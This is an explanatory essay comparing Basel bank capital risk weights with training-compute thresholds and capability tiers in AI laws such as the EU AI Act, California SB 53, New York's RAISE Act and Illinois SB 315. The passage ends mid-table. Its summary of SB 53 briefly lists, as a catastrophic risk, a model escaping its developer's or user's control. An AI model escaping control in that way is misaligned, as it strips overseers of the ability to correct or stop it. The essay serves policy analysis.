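# Compute thresholds and default capability tiers as a standardized approach to frontier AI obligations

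## The two-track idea in bank rules and AI law

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which the law imposes duties on an AI model's developer, or presumes that those duties apply. The European Union, California and New York have all set one by statute. Compute thresholds are appealing because a developer can count the arithmetic operations used in training, while nobody can yet measure how dangerous a model is.

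Bank regulators face a similar difficulty because they cannot observe in advance how much a bank will lose on its loans. Since the 1980s, they have sorted loans into classes and used a fixed percentage for each class to calculate how much capital the bank must hold. Some banks may use results from their own risk models instead, with a supervisor's permission. Compute thresholds and capability tiers (classes of AI models defined by what they can do) that apply by default resemble the fixed percentages, and a developer's own safety evaluation resembles the bank's risk model. The resemblance is worth examining because bank regulators have almost forty years of experience with such rules and AI regulators have very little.

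### Capital, risk weights and the two tracks

A bank's capital is mainly the money its owners have put into the business or left in it, rather than money the bank owes to depositors and other creditors. When a borrower fails to repay, the loss falls on capital first. Depositors are at risk only when the capital has run out.

How much capital a bank needs depends on what it has lent and to whom. The international standard comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions whose members agree to apply its standards to their internationally active banks. Take a loan of €100 million to a large company without a credit rating. Under the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, such a loan normally carries a risk weight of 100%. The risk weight is the percentage by which the bank multiplies the exposure (here, the amount of the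 loan) to get its risk-weighted assets. The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* then set total capital at no less than 8% of risk-weighted assets:

- Risk-weighted assets: €100 million × 100% = €100 million
- Required capital: €100 million × 8% = €8 million

If the borrower had a top credit rating, the weight would be 20% and the required capital €1.6 million. The bank does this for everything it holds, adds up the results and compares its capital with the total. (Real requirements are higher, because buffers come on top of the 8%, starting with another 2.5% of risk-weighted assets.)

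So the weight is a proxy. The regulator knows the rate at which companies of this class have tended to default, but not whether this particular company will.

Under the standardized approach, the regulator sets the weight and the bank looks it up. Under the internal-ratings-based (IRB) approach, the bank derives the weight from its own estimates of default and loss, which the Basel Committee allows only with the explicit approval of the bank's supervisor. If an approved model puts the weight of the unrated loan at 40%, the required capital drops from €8 million to €3.2 million. An output floor limits the total saving, because a bank's modelled risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of the standardized total.

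The internal-models track depends on the standardized default, which can operate on its own. A country that forbids internal models altogether still complies with the Basel Committee's standard, but a bank on the IRB approach must also run the standardized calculation to find its floor.

The tracks also arrived at different times, according to *History of the Basel Committee*, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee. Basel I, released in July 1988, introduced the 8% minimum and a common set of risk weights. Basel II, released in June 2004, added the IRB approach for credit risk; a 1996 amendment had first let banks use internal models for trading risks. Basel III, issued in December 2010 after the financial crisis and completed in 2017, raised the requirements. It ended with the output floor, which the Committee added because banks' own calculations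 had produced a worrying spread of results. Under the Committee's timetable, the final measures have applied since January 2023, with delays in some jurisdictions, according to the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank.

### Training compute as a proxy for risk

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training process adjusts step by step as it runs through data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 53,000 such chips for a week if all of them ran at full speed throughout. Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of such a run at roughly $7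 million, and that of a run ten times larger at $70 million, assuming a rental price that they call rather optimistic.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. That definition shifts as models improve, and legislators needed a fixed one. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), the first compute threshold in force was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. President Trump has since revoked the order. The Center for Data Innovation lists thresholds of 10^26 operations in California and New York and 10^25 in the European Union. In the EU, crossing the threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, which means the classification holds unless the developer proves that it should not.

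Although legislators worry about harm, the main reason to count operations instead is that some precautions, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, have to be in place during training, when there is no finished model to test. Developers plan large runs carefully and can estimate the compute beforehand. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who trains with less compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. They add that a cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs.

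Compute is connected to risk only through a long chain of inference. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to come with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater risk. Each of these links is loose. Some abilities appear in jumps while the loss falls smoothly, and the risk depends heavily on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler favor compute thresholds but still call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

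Testing capabilities directly shortens the chain but does not remove it. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that a capability is a source of risk, not a risk itself. A score on a test of hacking skill is one input to a risk estimate, which would also need to cover the attackers, their targets and the path from attack to damage. They also stress how little historical data on AI harms exists. Bank supervisors have much more data. They can observe thousands of loan outcomes a year and measure the losses in euros, so they can eventually check whether the risk weight for a class of loans was right. No comparable record exists for the catastrophes that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent.

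### The proposed correspondence

| Bank capital rules | Counterpart in AI law | Common function |
|---|---|---|
| Risk weight of a class of exposures | Class of models by training compute, or capability tier | Sets the burden without relying on the firm's own risk estimate |
| Supervisor's permission to use the IRB approach | Regulator's acceptance of a developer's self-assessment | Lets the firm's own evidence replace the default |
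| Output floor | Duties that no self-assessment can waive | Limits what a firm can gain by leaving the default |

The two regimes match least closely in the top row. A risk weight is multiplied by the size of the loan, so doubling the loan doubles the required capital. A compute threshold only determines whether duties apply, so a model at three times the threshold has the same duties as one just above it. Capability tiers would add more steps, but there would still be no amount to multiply. Coverage also differs, since even the safest loan gets a risk weight, though it may be zero, while a model below the threshold has no frontier duties.

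Bank rules and compute thresholds also differ in what they regulate. Risk weights attach to individual loans, but the bank as a whole must hold the capital. A compute threshold applies to individual models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for triggers based on the company instead, such as its yearly spending on AI research or on compute, on the grounds that many of the risks arise from what a developer does and not from the properties of any one model. Such a regime would apply to the whole company, as bank regulation does, though its calculations would resemble those of bank rules less than a compute threshold's do.

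A deeper disagreement concerns how far a compute class should determine a developer's obligations. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification, evaluation and risk assessment, and the results should decide which safeguards the developer needs. Their general rule is that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and less final the requirements attached to it should be. The standardized approach, by contrast, can take the place of an individual assessment, because a bank can stay on it forever and never build its own risk model.

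Heim and Koessler accept that a few precautionary safeguards could follow from compute alone, provided that the developer may drop them later if they prove unnecessary. This amounts to a small default tier, meaning a tier that applies until the regulator accepts evidence for another one. The remaining dispute is over how demanding such a default may be. A more demanding default gives developers a stronger reason to produce evidence, but it is also more unfair to those whose models are harmless.

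### Who has made the comparison

Few authors have compared AI rules with bank capital rules in any detail, and little has been written about the standardized approach specifically. Most related work compares something else. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares developers' safety frameworks with international risk management standards. Touzet and colleagues survey the use of risk models in five industries, including finance. *Scaling and Sustaining Standards*, a case study of the Basel Accords written with AI and biosecurity in mind, deals mostly with how the Basel Committee reached consensus. Its author judged Basel I too simple to contain financial risk effectively but saw value in starting simple and building up. The author was unenthusiastic about near-term attempts at a Basel-like standard for AI because there was so little agreement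 on the underlying problems.

*Frontier AI lab misalignment risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a former investment-bank trader, comes closer to risk weights. It proposes that AI companies hold capital, as a share of their revenue from selling model output, at rates that rise with the capability tier: 1–3% for narrow systems with formally verified outputs, 5–10% for general models that have passed outside testing, and 20–35% or more for highly capable models whose reasoning nobody can verify. The figures are only illustrative, but the top rate works as a punitive default, since a company would lower it by producing evidence. A commenter objected that banks hold capital because they pose direct financial risks, while the main worry about AI is loss of life. The trader agreed that the non-financial risks matter more and defended the scheme as a lever that policymakers actually control.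 That is a fair defense of the incentive, but it doesn't answer the objection about what capital is for, since a reserve covers financial losses and could not make up for an extinction.

The most developed proposal is by Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). "Macro-prudential" refers to risks that build up across a whole sector and not just within one firm. Mehta's subject is the models that AI companies use internally, and the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot. It translates six mechanisms of Basel III:

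- Risk-weighted capital buffers become testing, audit and access controls that grow with the risk of a deployment.
- The stricter tier for systemically important banks becomes a tier for the most consequential AI companies.
- Counter-cyclical buffers, which rise during credit booms, become controls that tighten when capabilities advance quickly.
- Disclosure templates become mandatory publication of compute use, evaluation results and incident counts.
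- "Living wills", the plans for winding up a failed bank, become plans for shutting down a dangerous model.
- The technical staff of central banks become a government unit with expertise in machine learning.

The choice between standardized weights and internal models is not among the six. Mehta compares the EU's category of models with systemic risk, which the 10^25 threshold defines, to the tier for systemically important banks, and finds no full existing counterpart for risk weights. This reading has some merit, because a rule that adds duties for only the few largest firms looks more like a surcharge on giant banks than a schedule of weights for every loan.

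To fill the gap Mehta proposes a measure called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of systems and users it could affect if it went wrong. A and R both run from 0 to 1. In Mehta's worked example, a company uses an internal research agent with C = 3 × 10^26 FLOP, A = 0.70 and R = 0.15. Multiplying the three gives 3.15 × 10^25. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so the evaluator uses the upper ends of the ranges for A and R, 0.85 and 0.25, which raises the result to about 6.4 × 10^25. The top tier starts at 5 × 10^25 (an illustrative line), so the incomplete disclosure puts the model in the top tier. Weak results on two further measures, testing effort and the stability of the model's safe behavior under pressure, lead to additional controls. The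 agent loses its ability to write to production software until an independent audit, and the company may not give it more users or tools.

This gives compute what it lacks as a counterpart to risk weights, which is an amount that other factors scale up or down. But Mehta defines A and R relative to the most autonomous and the most widely deployed systems in the sector, so a model's score can fall merely because a competitor has released something more autonomous. Bank loans don't have this problem, since a loan does not become safer when another bank makes a worse one. Someone also has to choose A and R, and Mehta expects companies to pick favorable values, as banks have picked favorable assumptions in their internal models. Mehta borrows the remedy from Basel: standard tables from which any trained evaluator would read the same values. The tables would serve as an output floor, and the company's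 own figure would be published beside the standard one. (Mehta describes Basel's 72.5% as a cap on modelled results, but it is a minimum.) These tables would be the true equivalent of the standardized approach, but Mehta leaves them for a future pilot.

Mehta acknowledges that the analogy fails in several ways. Capability is not a balance-sheet quantity, so an auditor has no accounts that must add up. This weakens A and R more than C, which a cloud provider can at least check against usage records. Investors who distrust a bank's reported ratios continuously reprice its risk, but no market does this for AI companies, which removes an outside check, particularly on self-assessment. There is also no central bank to provide emergency money if the safeguards fail. Capability cycles last weeks to quarters, while credit cycles last years. According to the BIS history, Basel II took almost six years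 to prepare, and Heim and Koessler found that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, compute would grow about 4,000-fold while a committee prepared one revision.

Mehta also anticipates a harsher criticism, that ratios and tiers without these supporting conditions would look rigorous but give false assurance. Mehta replies that the scheme copies the function of Basel's tools, not their form, and that pilot exercises should test the measures before anyone relies on them. The paper reports no such exercises, so this testing is still only a proposal. The criticism also applies more strongly to a product of three estimates than to a plain count of operations, which isn't presented as a measure of risk.

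## How Basel's default risk weights are built

To build a default risk weight, a regulator sorts exposures into classes, picks an observable fact about each exposure as an indicator of its risk, and assigns a percentage to each value of that indicator. The Basel Committee has done this for credit risk three times, in 1988, 2004 and 2017. Banks can look up the resulting weights, but setting them took a good deal of judgment, and banks soon learned to work around them.

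### The weights of 1988

The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), the text of Basel I, sorted exposures mainly by the type of borrower and its country. It divided countries by whether they belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

| Weight | Main exposures under Basel I |
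|---|---|
| 0% | Cash; debt of OECD central governments; debt of any central government in its own currency, if the bank also funds it in that currency |
| 20% | Loans to OECD banks; loans of up to one year to banks elsewhere; loans to multilateral development banks |
| 50% | Loans fully secured by a mortgage on a home that the borrower lives in or lets |
| 100% | Loans to companies and other private borrowers; longer loans to banks outside the OECD; foreign-currency debt of governments outside the OECD; everything else |

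(There was also a 10% weight, which national supervisors could choose for some public-sector debt.)

These indicators appealed mostly because anyone could check them. The Committee admitted to "broad-brush judgements" and warned banks not to use the weights for pricing loans. Some of the judgments rested on evidence, such as the 50% weight for mortgages, which had a very low record of loss in most countries. Others had little to do with losses. State-owned companies got the full 100% partly so that they would have no advantage over private competitors. Short-term loans to banks in any country got 20% because the Committee wanted to keep the international market for such loans liquid. The Committee separated OECD countries from the rest after banks objected to the alternative, a simple split between domestic and foreign borrowers. The most important argument was that members of the European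 Community had committed themselves to treating one another's governments and banks alike, which a domestic/foreign split would have made awkward.

### The current weights

Basel II brought in credit ratings, the grades that private agencies give to borrowers for their ability to repay. AAA is the best grade, and anything below BBB− counts as speculative. In countries that allow banks to use ratings for this purpose, the Basel Committee now sets these weights:

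| Rating | Governments | Banks | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA− | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| A+ to A− | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| BBB+ to BBB− | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| BB+ to BB− | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B+ to B− | 100% | 100% | 150% |
| Below B− | 150% | 150% | 150% |
| Unrated | 100% | 40%, 75% or 150%, by a separate grading | 100% (85% for smaller companies) |

Countries that don't allow ratings use a risk weight of 100% for most companies and 65% for companies with exchange-listed securities that the bank judges to be sound. Where ratings do apply, the bank must still examine the borrower. It must use a higher weight if it finds more risk than the rating implies, but it can't use a lower weight if it finds less.

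For mortgages, the indicator is the loan-to-value ratio (LTV), which is the loan divided by the value of the property. A lower LTV means the property can lose more of its value before the bank loses money. Loans that depend on income from the property, such as rent, get higher weights because a fall in rents reduces both the borrower's ability to pay and the value of the collateral.

| LTV | Ordinary home loan | Loan that depends on the property's income |
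|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 50–60% | 25% | 35% |
| 60–80% | 30% | 45% |
| 80–90% | 40% | 60% |
| 90–100% | 50% | 75% |
| Over 100% | 70% | 105% |

The weight applies to the whole loan, so the capital requirement jumps at each boundary. On a home worth €200,000, a loan of €160,000 requires €3,840 of capital (160,000 × 30% × 8%). One more euro of lending moves the loan into the next band and raises the requirement to about €5,120. The Committee also lets countries use a method without jumps for ordinary home loans. The part of the loan up to 55% of the property's value gets a 20% weight, and the rest gets the borrower's own weight, typically 75% for an individual. At that weight, each extra euro of lending above the 55% mark adds six cents to the requirement. Compute thresholds work like the first method, since one more operation can trigger the full set of duties.

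### One portfolio under both sets of rules

Suppose a bank holds five exposures of €100 million each. They include bonds issued by a BBB-rated OECD government in its own currency, a two-year loan to another bank, and home loans that each have a loan-to-value ratio (LTV) of 75%.

| Exposure | Basel I weight | Basel I capital | Current weight | Current capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of the bank's own government | 0% | €0 | 0% (by national discretion) | €0 |
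| Loan to an A-rated OECD bank | 20% | €1.6m | 30% | €2.4m |
| Home loans | 50% | €4.0m | 30% | €2.4m |
| Loan to an AA-rated company | 100% | €8.0m | 20% | €1.6m |
| Loan to a B-rated company | 100% | €8.0m | 150% | €12.0m |
| **Total** | | **€21.6m** | | **€18.4m** |

The total falls by about 15%, but the larger change is in the two company loans. Basel I required the same capital for both, whereas the current rules require more than seven times as much for the weaker company as for the stronger one.

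### Are the defaults conservative?

A default is conservative if it overstates the risk, so that a firm that wants lighter treatment has to prove its risk is lower. The argument for default tiers in AI law depends on the defaults being conservative. Basel's standardized approach is not always conservative, though people often assume it is, and government debt is the clearest counterexample.

Under the Committee's table, the bonds in the example would get a 50% weight, which requires €4 million of capital. The zero weight comes from a separate rule that lets a national supervisor set a lower weight for its own government's debt if the debt is in domestic currency and the bank funds it in that currency. Other countries' supervisors may then let their banks use the same weight. At a zero weight, the bank could hold ten times as many of these bonds without needing more risk-based capital.

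The zero weight has some justification, because a government that issues its own currency can always create the money to repay, and banks need a liquid asset that they can sell in a hurry. In 1988 the Basel Committee listed not discouraging banks from holding such assets as an advantage of risk weights. But the argument is weaker for a country in a currency union. Greece, an OECD member that uses the euro, cut the face value of its privately held bonds by more than half in 2012, and a weight of zero is not a cautious estimate of that risk. The zero weight also benefits the governments whose supervisors choose it, because it makes their debt cheaper for banks to hold.

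Under Basel I, a lack of information never helped a borrower, because 100% was both the highest risk weight and the default for anything that fitted no other category. Now a company rated B gets 150% and an unrated company gets 100%, so on these weights alone, a weak borrower is better off without a rating. Anyone designing a default tier for AI models would want to avoid this, because a developer who leaves a model untested should not get lighter duties than one who tests it and reports a bad result.

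So the standardized weights are conservative for some classes and lenient for others. That a regulator set a weight doesn't tell us which.

### Arbitrage within a class

Regulatory capital arbitrage means reducing required capital without a matching reduction in risk. David Jones's *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000) is a well-known account of it. When a single risk weight covers both safe and risky borrowers, it is too high for the safe ones and too low for the risky ones, so a bank gains by selling its safe loans and keeping its risky ones.

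Basel I requires €8 million of capital for each of the two company loans, or €16 million in total. Suppose the bank's own analysts think that the AA loan needs €2 million and the B loan €12 million, so the requirement is more than their total of €14 million. The bank then sells the AA loan and lends the money to a second B-rated company. The requirement and the bank's reported capital ratio stay the same, but the analysts' total rises to €24 million.

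Banks could do this on a large scale through securitization, in which a bank pools loans and sells investors bonds that are repaid from the borrowers' payments. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999) reviewed more than 130 research papers for the Basel Committee, in a group that included Jones. It reports that by March 1998 the ten largest US bank holding companies had about $200 billion of securitized loans outstanding, excluding mortgages, which on average was more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Banks also securitize for other reasons, such as cheaper funding, so the figure is an upper limit on arbitrage by this route.

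The same review reports that, under the simple weights, the average capital ratio of major banks in the Group of Ten countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, and that banks with little capital rebuilt it faster where supervisors applied the standard firmly. Part of the rise may be due to pressure from investors, and part may not be real, since arbitrage also raises the reported ratio. Jackson and colleagues called the research inconclusive on whether banks had moved into riskier loans within each class, because outsiders can hardly measure how much risk a bank is taking. They were more certain that banks had learned to exploit the broad classes and that, for some banks, the ratios were starting to lose their meaning.

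Banks can also exploit the boundaries between risk classes. Under Basel I, a €100 million loan to a Thai bank required €1.6 million of capital if it ran for a year and €8 million if it ran for longer. The Cato Institute's *International Banking Regulation* argues that the Accord encouraged short-term lending between banks and so contributed to the Asian crisis of 1997–98, when foreign lenders could withdraw quickly. Cato is a libertarian think tank that generally dislikes such rules, and the crisis had many causes. But the risk weights did favor short-term loans, and the Committee deliberately set them that way to protect the liquidity of the interbank market.

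Finer classes reduce the problem but can't eliminate it. Under the current weights, replacing the AA loan with a second B loan would raise the required capital from €13.6 million to €24 million. But every class still contains better and worse borrowers, and the unrated class contains nearly every borrower the agencies haven't assessed.

### How the Committee calibrated the 2017 revision

Basel III, as first issued in 2010, did not change the standardized weights for credit risk, according to *Revision of the Standardised Approach for Credit Risk*, a 2018 book chapter. The Committee began revising them in December 2014, when it proposed replacing ratings entirely with a few other indicators. Management Solutions' *Revisions to the Standardised Approach for credit risk*, a consultancy's summary, lists the revisions' aims as including less national discretion and a closer link between the standardized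 and IRB approaches. Respondents called the complete removal of ratings "unnecessary and undesirable", according to the Committee's abstract as reposted by beSpacific.

The second proposal, in December 2015, restored ratings but required banks to check them. It also changed the indicators for property loans. The first proposal had included the debt service coverage ratio, which compares a borrower's income with the payments due. This ratio may well predict default better than LTV, but Regulation Tomorrow's *Latest Basel Committee consultation on revisions to the standardised approach for credit* (2015) reports that the Committee dropped it because countries could not apply it consistently. Banks would instead have to assess the borrower's ability to pay before lending, but the result would not affect the risk weight. RegAlert's *Revisions to the Standardised Approach for Credit Risk* (2015)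 notes that the percentages were still preliminary, pending an impact study.

The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2017), published with the final rules in December 2017, estimated the effect of the whole reform package on 248 banks, using their data from the end of 2015. Minimum required capital, excluding market risk, would fall by 0.5%, according to figures in the Open Risk Manual, an online reference work. The Committee's next *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2018) used data from 206 banks at the end of 2017 and estimated a rise of 1.7%. Part of the difference came from more cautious assumptions about how some countries would apply the rules on operational risk (losses from fraud, errors and failed systems).

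These studies estimate how much capital banks would need under the new package, which is what finance ministries and banks most wanted to know. They can't show that 75% is the right weight for a BBB-rated company, since that would require a comparison with losses over many years. The 2017 study also used banks' existing portfolios and made no assumptions about how banks would respond, although the Committee's own researchers had shown in 1999 that banks adjust their portfolios in response to the weights.

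The Committee has revised the weights slowly. Almost 16 years passed between Basel I and Basel II, and another 13 and a half before the Committee finished the 2017 weights, which took effect no sooner than eight years after the first proposal.

### What a default needs in order to work

The indicators the Committee has tried failed in different ways. Debt service coverage could not be measured the same way in every country. OECD membership was easy to observe and impossible for a borrower to fake, but it did little to predict whether a government would repay. The length of an interbank loan was also easy to observe and was somewhat related to risk, but a bank could easily shorten it by lending for a year and then renewing.

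LTV does better because the Basel Committee designed it to be hard to inflate. Someone independent of the bank's lending decision must appraise the property without counting on future price rises, and the value may not exceed the purchase price. The bank then keeps that value for the life of the loan, so a housing boom doesn't lower the risk weight, though the bank can count improvements to the building. The Committee also tells national supervisors to check the mortgage weights against defaults in their own country and lets them raise weights that prove too low.

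A default therefore needs an indicator that is observable, predictive of risk and hard to manipulate. Training compute is observable and fairly hard to manipulate, but like OECD membership, it is a weak predictor of risk. AI regulators also have no record of losses they could use to correct it.

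## What AI laws require above a compute threshold

Legislators have based laws on training compute even though it predicts risk poorly. The European Union, California and South Korea already impose duties on developers whose models exceed a compute threshold, and New York and Illinois will follow in 2027. The thresholds differ by a factor of ten, but the duties are fairly similar. Most of them require developers to assess the risks of their own models, whereas Basel's standardized approach spares banks from assessing their own risks.

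| Law | Threshold (operations) | Revenue test | Main duties | Start | Can a developer contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 (10^23 indicates a general-purpose model) | None | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Yes |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500m a year for the heavier duties | Release report; incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: risk framework and assessments | January 2026 | No |
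| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement | January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | January 2027 (disclosure statement); January 2028 (framework and audit) | No |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 (draft decree) | None | Manage risks over the system's life; protect users; report to the ministry | January 2026 | Unclear; a draft notice added risk criteria |
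| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Notify the government; report security measures and test results | October 2023, revoked January 2025 | No |

### The European Union

The EU uses two compute figures. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, is the European Commission's indicator that a model is general-purpose, meaning it can perform many different tasks. All developers of such models have some basic duties, whatever the model's risk. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains who counts as a developer of such a model. It was published two weeks before the duties began to apply on August 2, 2025.

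The higher figure, 10^25 FLOP, separates ordinary general-purpose models from those with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the danger of large-scale harm. The legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than that much compute. The Commission can also, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, add a model below the threshold to the systemic-risk class if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

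According to Heim and Koessler, Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission, and Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026.

### The three American states

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), classifies developers in two steps.

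A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Before releasing the model, the developer must publish a short report of basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

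A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

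- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability levels at which the developer would consider a model dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, and the security of unreleased models. The developer must summarize its risk assessments in the release report. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

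Under the revenue test, two companies that train identical models can have different duties. If each uses 2 × 10^26 operations, but one had $300 million in revenue last year and the other $2 billion, only the second needs a framework. Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to large developers, so the first company would break the law by missing an incident-reporting deadline but would face no fine. Because the test measures revenue, not funding, a laboratory with billions from investors but no product on sale would also avoid the heavier duties. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but a company that trains with this much compute isn't behind on that measure.

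New York's rules are now nearly the same as California's. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on March 27, 2026, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. The original version defined large developers by compute. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment adopted California's revenue test instead and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, or $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

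The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, still goes further than California's in some respects. Frontier developers must report an incident within 72 hours. Large frontier developers must also file a statement identifying their owners and contacts before they develop or deploy a frontier model in the state, and they must pay a share of the regulator's costs. Academic research at accredited universities in the state is exempt. A new office within the Department of Financial Services, New York's bank regulator, will run the scheme and may add reporting requirements by regulation.

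Illinois went further again. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the state matches New York's 72-hour deadline. The more important addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, which neither California nor New York requires, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. (The firm also credits Illinois with going beyond California by requiring an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns, but SB 53 already contains that requirement.)

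Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

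### South Korea and the revoked federal order

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The compute threshold is in the decree, not the act. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Science and ICT, in its legislative notice for the decree, labeled systems with at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute "high-performance AI". Operators of these systems may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report on these measures.

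The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that these duties are separate from those for "high-impact" systems, a class that depends on how people use a system. A system can belong to both classes and then has both sets of duties. (Stimson gives the threshold as operations per second, but that would measure the speed of a computer. Cooley's cumulative total is the quantity that the other laws use.)

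A South Korean draft notice on safety duties combined the compute threshold with risk-based criteria, according to the law firm Baker Botts. If a system must meet both conditions, high compute alone would not trigger the duties, and South Korea would rely less on the compute threshold than any of the American states do.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 figure in the United States. It required companies to notify the federal government if they were developing or planning to develop a model above the threshold. They also had to report how they protected the model's parameters from theft and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. As Heim and Koessler mention, a separate threshold covered ownership of large computing clusters, based on how many operations they could perform per second. Since the order was revoked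 in January 2025, the 10^26 figure has had legal force in the United States only through state law.

### Triggers, presumptions and filters

The three state laws use a compute threshold as a fixed trigger, which applies the duties to every model above it. A developer could dispute the operation count, its revenue or whether its model is general enough to qualify, but none of the three laws has a procedure for showing that a model is harmless. In the EU, exceeding the threshold creates a rebuttable presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, so the developer may try to prove that it lacks them.

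A threshold can also serve as a filter that selects models for closer examination, and the safeguards then depend on what the examination finds. A filter's classifications may or may not be open to dispute. California's threshold is a fixed trigger, but it works largely as a filter because a large developer above it must examine its models and then decide what to do about the risks.

Heim and Koessler, who want compute to serve only as a filter, start from five decisions that a regulator has to make:

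1. which risks to counter
2. which models could pose them
3. which measurable feature identifies those models
4. at what value of that feature the risk begins
5. what to require above that value

No available measure works well for both the third and fifth decisions. The regulator needs something easy to measure for the third, because companies must know in advance whether the law covers them, and something that tracks risk closely for the fifth, because safeguards can be expensive.

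Heim and Koessler therefore propose using compute and capability evaluations in sequence. A compute threshold would first exclude the great majority of models, which are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm, with little burden on anyone, and only the rest would need evaluation. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a thorough ecological risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. The EU's Digital Services Act also uses a threshold, requiring online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. Heim and Koessler also stress that most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute. A discriminatory hiring tool, for example, does harm because of how an employer uses it, and it may have needed very little compute.

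They consider the EU AI Act and the American order mostly consistent with this design. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, starts out more critical but reaches a similar position. Ansari is concerned that models increasingly gain capability from computation after training, when people use them, which training thresholds don't count. Ansari still considers the thresholds a useful first screen and rejects only the idea that they could be enough by themselves.

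I find the case for a filter persuasive as far as it concerns compute, but it leaves the harder half of the problem open.

The second stage needs capability levels at which particular safeguards become compulsory. The state laws leave the developer to set those levels.

### What the developer still has to judge

Under the standardized approach to bank capital, the regulator sets the starting figure for a loan, so two banks with the same loan start from the same capital requirement. Each bank must still examine the borrower, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely the borrower is to default.

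No law specifies which safeguards a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations needs. The laws fix some duties completely, but the content of others depends on the developer's own assessment.

| Duty | What the law fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Notification or disclosure statement | Who must file it and when | Nothing about risk |
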